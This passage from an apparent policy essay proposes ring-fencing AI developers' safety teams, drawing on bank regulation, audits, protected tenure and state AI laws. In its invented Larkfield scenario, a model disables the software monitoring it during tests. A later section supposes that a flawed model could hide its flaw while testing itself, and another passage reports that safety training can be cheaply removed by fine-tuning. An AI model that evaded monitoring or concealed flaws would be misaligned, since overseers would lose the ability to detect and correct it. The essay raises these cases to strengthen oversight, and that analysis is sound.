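Governments can override private custody even while a developer is solvent. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

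Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the security concerns behind it. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to use "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A senior official later blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5, Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). British ministers, by contrast, had to defend HSBC's exemption from the ring-fence in Parliament.

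A custodian would have had to obey the same order. It could also have lost the use of its foreign staff, including any who tested the models for danger. The order stopped people from using the models but did not require Anthropic to hand over the weights. It is therefore evidence that a government can cut off access quickly, but it is not evidence about whether a government could force a custodian to provide access.

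### Why nobody can fence open weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. From then on, no custodian can limit copying, keep filters in place or choose who uses the model. A licence may forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the rights holder must find the offender and win in court, possibly in another country.

Safety training does not solve this, because users can remove it cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several demonstrations, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Researchers have also removed safety training from a closed model through a service that let customers adjust it. A developer can withdraw such a service, unlike published weights.

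Publishing the weights of a harmless model does no harm. Dario Amodei wrote for Anthropic in July 2026 that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that the company had never sought a ban on open weights. A ring-fence can help only with the decision to publish, where it guards against commercial pressure, for example from executives who want to win users from a competitor. The failure of the corporate group is less of a threat to an open model's availability, since anyone who has downloaded the model can keep running it after the developer has closed.

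## What a ring-fence for an AI developer would require

An AI developer could copy some of the British bank rules almost word for word. Others are written for a function that earns its own money and owns the assets it uses, and a safety unit does neither. The table shows the nearest version of each barrier for such a unit, the danger it would guard against, and who outside management could enforce it.

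| Bank barrier | Version for a safety unit | Commercial pressure | Group failure | Possible enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate company | A subsidiary or foundation that employs the staff | Weak by itself | Yes, if it holds its own cash | A court |
| Its own capital and cash | Several years' salaries in trust and a fixed share of computing power | Yes | Yes for salaries; for computing power, only under a separate supply contract | The trustee, with an auditor to measure the computing power |
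| An independent board | Independent directors who appoint the unit's head and can dismiss that person only for stated reasons | Yes | No | A regulator that must approve the directors |
| Limits on pay | Fixed salaries, no bonuses for releases and no shares in the developer | Yes | No | An auditor |
| Separate accounts and records | A right to test every model, released or not, and to read logs and incident reports | Yes | Only if a buyer must honour it | An auditor or regulator with the same access |
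| Shared services only from inside the fence or from a service company | No sound equivalent, because the developer owns the models; a contract can promise access | Partly | Partly | A court, probably too slowly |
| Market prices for dealings with the group | No sound equivalent, because few comparable deals exist to set a price | No | No | Nobody |

The barriers on appointment, pay and access provide most of the protection against commercial pressure, and a developer could adopt all three without creating a separate company. A separate company matters mainly if the group fails, because it lets a court tell which money belongs to which company.

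The rules on shared services are the hardest part of a bank's ring-fence to apply to an AI developer. A bank can meet the PRA's current rule by moving its computers into a company that only runs them, but a safety unit cannot move the models it studies in this way because people outside the unit are still building them.

### Protected tenure and a separate fund

Caputo bases a design for safety teams on independent American agencies such as the Federal Reserve. A president who controlled the Federal Reserve might stimulate the economy before every election and leave the damage for later. To prevent this, its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for good cause. The Federal Reserve also covers its costs with interest on the government securities it holds, so it does not depend on Congress for money.

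A developer would need to copy this at two levels, because neither would be much use without the other. At the top, a board or trust must be able to overrule the chief executive. Below it, the safety staff and their advisory group would report directly to that board or trust, with ratified appointments, protected tenure and a separate fund.

Staggered terms can matter as much as protection from dismissal. Suppose an advisory group has five members serving five-year terms, with one term ending each year. A new chief executive who could fill every vacancy would still need three years to choose a majority. With one-year terms, like those at OpenAI, the whole group can change within a year. Caputo adds that such quick rotation leaves a group little time to build experience.

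Caputo accepts that protected teams would slow decisions and use money that could bring the benefits of AI to people sooner. Since the Supreme Court's decision in Seila Law v. CFPB, American courts have increasingly rejected independent agencies for similar reasons. Caputo replies that independence is easier to justify inside a company, because a company's executives also pursue profit, whereas a president at least serves the public.

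This is a fair reply, but the Federal Reserve's protections come from a law that a president cannot repeal alone, while a developer's board could quickly repeal its own protections, perhaps after the chief executive had persuaded a few directors. Caputo concludes that developers would still need outside regulation.

### Three lines and an internal auditor

A protected safety unit can also make mistakes or serve its own interests, and Schuett's proposals add a check on it. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), research leads and product managers form the first line, as business units do in a bank. One senior executive should answer for the risks they all take, because sharing the responsibility tends to dilute it. A chief risk officer leads the second line, which challenges the first.

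In 2022, Schuett advised companies against giving second-line work to their existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. The leading developers did not yet have staff who formally assess each model before its release, but the advice is still useful for deciding which staff to ring-fence. The protections matter most for the people who test models and advise on releases, since a scientist who studies alignment may not want to argue about launch dates.

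Schuett explains that the chief risk officer would tell the board how large a risk is, while the head of audit would tell it how far to trust that estimate. Auditors could ask why evaluators had left some capabilities untested, or sit in on meetings to see whether staff were explaining away bad results. Whistleblowers could also go to the auditors without confidential information leaving the company.

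Few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett also acknowledges that the case for the three lines model is based on plausible reasoning rather than robust evidence.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes three kinds of audit, which examine a model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way people make decisions. Audits of decisions are the cheapest and would cover most of a ring-fence, including who approved a release and who overruled whom. But they can miss technical failures. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, yet it left known software weaknesses unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017. An auditor who reads a promise of computing power should therefore also check the machines' logs to see whether it was delivered.

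The paper favours a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This keeps the most sensitive material in the company while giving outsiders some reason to trust the findings. Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, but the paper cites an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could be released before an annual audit is finished. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which is too slow to settle a dispute about a launch planned for the following week. Neither the auditors nor the internal team in the White House accord can stop a launch, so a ring-fence also needs someone else with the power to delay one.

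### A disputed release at an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Larkfield builds a ring-fence from these proposals. Larkfield is invented, and all the figures are illustrative. Its safety unit has 200 people, who cost $500,000 each a year, and it spends another $20 million a year on outside tests. Larkfield puts three years of this budget, $360 million, into a trust and tops it up every January.

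The unit also gets 5% of Larkfield's 400,000 chips. At $2 an hour each, these 20,000 chips cost about $350 million a year, nearly three times the rest of the unit's budget, so a promise that covered only salaries would leave out most of the cost. The share applies to each year's total, unlike OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team. An auditor checks it every quarter. The unit may lend idle chips to product teams if it can recall them within a day.

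A committee of five outsiders with staggered five-year terms appoints the unit's head. A public regulator must approve each new member, although no American regulator has this role today. The unit can delay a release for two weeks, and the committee can extend the delay to eight weeks in total. After that, Larkfield's board may release the model if it publishes the committee's objections.

Larkfield plans to launch a model on a Monday. In 3 of 200 long tests, the model switched off the software that was monitoring it. The product team considers this a harmless quirk of the test, but the safety unit wants two weeks to find the cause. Each week of delay would cost Larkfield $40 million.

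The committee estimates a 2% chance that the behaviour will cause $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $200 million. It thinks two weeks of work would halve the expected loss, and a third week would reduce it by only another $10 million. Larkfield would have to pay for only a fifth of any damage.

| Illustrative figures | Two weeks of delay | A third week |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Larkfield | $80 million | $40 million |
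| Expected damage avoided | $100 million | $10 million |
| Part of that damage Larkfield would have paid for | $20 million | $2 million |

An executive who considered only Larkfield's money would launch on Monday. The committee considers everyone's losses, so it approves two weeks of delay but refuses a third week. In reality nobody could estimate the 2% with much confidence, which makes the choice of estimator more important.

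During those two weeks, the executives cannot take away the unit's chips, replace its head or offer its staff a bonus for finishing early. They could still try to describe the model as a minor update that needs no review, much as xAI argued that its rule on lying did not apply to a coding model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a new model is hard to define in law because developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. They suggest that developers might have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whatever the developers call it. Larkfield's contract could use the same test and let the safety unit decide when a change meets it.

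The eight-week limit caps Larkfield's loss from a dispute at $320 million, which gives executives less reason to try to get rid of the committee. The limit also means that the ring-fence cannot permanently stop a dangerous release, which only a public authority could do.

### The same developer loses its main investor

The next summer, Larkfield's main investor withdraws. The safety unit's trust has $300 million left, and the finance director asks to borrow $200 million of it. Larkfield spends $800 million a month, so the loan would keep the company open for about a week. The trustee refuses. A small fund is easier to defend in a crisis because taking the money would hardly help the company.

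The chips are a bigger problem. The investor also owns the data centres that hold 18,000 of the unit's 20,000 chips, and it cuts off access to those chips when Larkfield stops paying. The unit rents the other 2,000 in its own name from a different supplier, for $35 million a year. These are enough to run and test Larkfield's existing models, but not to train large new ones.

If the unit keeps only 40 people, it will spend $55 million a year and can pay severance and still operate for about five years. It therefore needs a much smaller reserve to survive the company's insolvency than three years' pay for 200 people. The larger reserve is useful mainly while the company is healthy, because staff whose salaries are safe can more easily oppose its executives.

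Creditors could still challenge the last payment into the trust. American bankruptcy law lets them recover some transfers made in the two years before a filing if the company was already insolvent and received too little in return. The unit's right to test the models would also become a claim against a bankrupt company. A buyer could ignore that right unless someone, such as a separate custodian of the weights, could make access a condition of the sale.

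### Objections to separating safety work

Safety researchers often need daily contact with the people training a model, because if they hear of odd behaviour only after training, they may be too late to change anything. This is a good reason not to move the whole safety unit into another company or building. It is a much weaker argument against separate appointments and pay, because people can share an office and answer to different managers.

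Larkfield could place 120 of its safety staff with the training teams and keep the other 80 as testers who had no part in building the model. The safety unit would decide the pay and promotion of all 200. Some of the 120 would probably come to share the training engineers' views, so the unit should move them between teams from time to time. These staff should also wait before testing or auditing anything they helped design.

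Executives may also find it easier to ignore a separate unit than a trusted colleague. Schuett, writing about the three lines, mentions that internal auditors in other industries have a reputation for intervening too late. Larkfield's executives cannot ignore a unit that can hold back a release, but many important choices come months earlier, when engineers decide what to train a model to do. Safety staff who move to a separate unit may lose influence over those choices. A developer that is willing to create a safety subsidiary but not to let it delay anything would do better to leave its safety staff where they are.

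A ring-fence could also reassure outsiders without making any model safer, as may have happened with American banks' securities affiliates in the 1920s. Schuett cites a similar worry that a company may gain more from being seen to have audits than from what they find.

Publishing results would reduce this danger. Larkfield could report each year how often its safety unit asked for a delay, how often the committee agreed, and how many chip-hours the unit received. A year with no requests would be hard to interpret, because it could mean the models were safe or the testers had given up. Outside evaluators could help determine which by repeating some of the tests.

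### Researchers who depend on the developer's models

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Safety researchers at such a company are likely to rely on the same models to write tests, run experiments and read logs.

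A fence that cut safety staff off from the developer's models would leave them much slower than the product teams they check. If the staff keep using the models, executives can decide which version the staff get. A flawed model might also conceal its flaw while helping to test itself or its successor. Ring-fenced banks don't have a similar problem, because their computers have no aims that could distort an audit.

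Larkfield could promise to give its safety unit every new internal model on the day product teams receive it. The unit could also keep an older version that nobody else can change, and pay for a competitor's model to repeat the most important tests.

Random checks by humans would also help. They would reveal a widespread problem, but would probably miss a single act of sabotage. Suppose AI agents produce 5,000 analyses a week for the unit, and its staff check a random 500. If 50 of the analyses contain a fault that a checker would recognise, the chance of missing all 50 is about 0.5% (0.9^50). If only one does, the chance of missing it is 90%. Staff should therefore also check every analysis that could decide a release.

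*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated their research. The reports would cover what share of the automated work people examine, whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge it, and whether they can intervene before others build on the results. A developer could apply these measures to its own safety unit without waiting for a law.

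### Common rules for rivals

If Larkfield waits two weeks and a rival does not, the rival may win customers from Larkfield. Part of Larkfield's $80 million loss would then be the rival's gain, so society would lose less than Larkfield did. But those customers might be using a less carefully tested model, in which case the delay would prevent less damage than the committee expected. Larkfield can limit this problem by keeping its holds short, but cannot solve it alone.

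Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes to bind all the leading developers through self-regulation under public supervision. The model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. It has more than 3,000 member firms, and a broker cannot trade securities without joining. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The SEC approves its rules and requires a majority of its directors to be independent of the industry. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently ban a member, which can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

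Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join one self-regulatory body, the Frontier Model Forum. All the major developers except xAI belonged to this industry group in April 2026. Each member would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

Minor rule changes, such as an update to a test, could take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them. Larger changes would need public comment and the agency's approval, which the law would require within months. The rules could set a minimum testing period and a minimum share of revenue to be spent on safety. If a developer released a model without completing the required tests, the body could suspend the model and fine the company.

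This plan answers the objection about rivals better than Caputo's or Schuett's, because every member would have to meet the same requirements. It would be less effective against foreign competitors, who could still gain time unless American law also applied to them.

The member developers might also capture the body. If 12 developers each had a seat, the board would need at least 13 independent directors to outvote them, and each developer would have far more political influence than an ordinary broker. Thomas recognises this risk but expects an agency to watch a dozen companies more closely than the SEC can watch thousands. The record of stock analysts after 2003 suggests that common rules would not be enough without a credible threat of punishment.

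Requiring a company to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety would be a poor defence against group failure. If Larkfield's revenue halved, its required safety spending would halve too, just when the company had most reason to skimp on safety. A fund that the company had already paid into would avoid this. Thomas doesn't propose protected tenure for safety staff, but the body could add it to its rules, which would give Caputo's protections an outside enforcer.

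### What existing laws and the EU code require

California, New York and Illinois already regulate how large developers manage catastrophic risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

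| | Internal governance | Independent audit | Money, staff or computing power | Structural separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework that describes internal governance, and follow it | Not required | No requirement | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework on a similar model | Not required | No requirement | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a similar framework and follow it | Every year from 2028 | No requirement | Not required |
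| EU code of practice | Assign responsibility for managing and checking risks, and report the results to the board or a similar body | The company must arrange checks, but may do so internally | Resources that suit the risk, with no fixed amount | Not required |

SB 53 leaves the content of internal governance almost entirely to the developer. A company could comply by naming a safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss at any time. Earlier California proposals would have required outside audits, but legislators dropped them, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

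Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the main difference from the other two states. The following details come from an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* than the one the governor signed in July 2026. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

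This is the closest any of the three states comes to examining a ring-fence. An auditor could report, for instance, that a head of safety had an impressive title but no real authority. The developer would have to give that person more authority only if its own framework had promised it.

The EU code is the only one of the four that deals with resources. Under the code, a company's board should oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This would give a safety team a useful argument in a budget meeting, but it is much vaguer than a promise of 5% of the company's chips.

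### Whistleblowers and separate companies

Whistleblower protection is the closest thing in the state laws to protected tenure. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the authorities or to a manager. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

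This is strong protection, but it covers only serious warnings. The testers at Larkfield did not know whether their model was dangerous and wanted two weeks to find out. A manager who replaced them for being slow might not break the law. The kind of tenure Caputo proposes would cover this more ordinary disagreement.

A ring-fence could accidentally weaken legal protection for whistleblowers. SB 53's rules against retaliation apply to frontier developers, which it defines as those that train the largest models. A separate safety company would train no such models, so a court might find that the rules did not apply to it as an employer. Its employment contracts should therefore include the same protection.

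A developer could not easily escape these laws altogether by splitting into several companies, because California and Illinois count the revenue of companies under common control when deciding whether a developer is large enough to have the full set of duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already use similar tests in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies.

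### Who would enforce the fence

A developer could give a voluntary ring-fence some legal force today. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own published framework. If Larkfield wrote its committee's powers and the 5% share of chips into its framework, executives who ignored them would be breaking the law.

However, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, while one week of delay costs Larkfield $40 million. Larkfield could also change its framework and would have up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could weaken the fence and release the model before explaining the change. A better law would require notice before any change to the fence and set penalties that rose with the value of the release.

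Private enforcers can protect only parts of the ring-fence. A trustee can refuse to hand over money, and a separate supplier of chips can keep its contract with the safety unit, but neither can make executives reveal a model or listen to an objection. The Illinois auditors will see more, but only once a year.

ARI proposes permanent government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks. They would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework met minimum federal standards. The second check could catch thin documents like the one Anthropic wrote for California. If private auditors later took over some of the work, developers would pay them through a regulator-run fund, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

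ARI would also make each developer name an officer responsible for its framework, but the plan does not protect that officer's job or budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, but do not endorse, a law requiring a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. If such a law also required the examiners' consent before a company could dismiss the officer, it would protect the officer's job as well as the reporting line.

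Permanent examiners would best enforce most of a fence, because they could notice within days that a safety unit had lost its chips and order the company to return them. They would need money and technical staff that no American regulator now has for this purpose. They might also waive the rules in an emergency, as the Federal Reserve did with its exemptions from Section 23A. The law could let them suspend part of a fence only for a fixed period and require them to publish their reasons.
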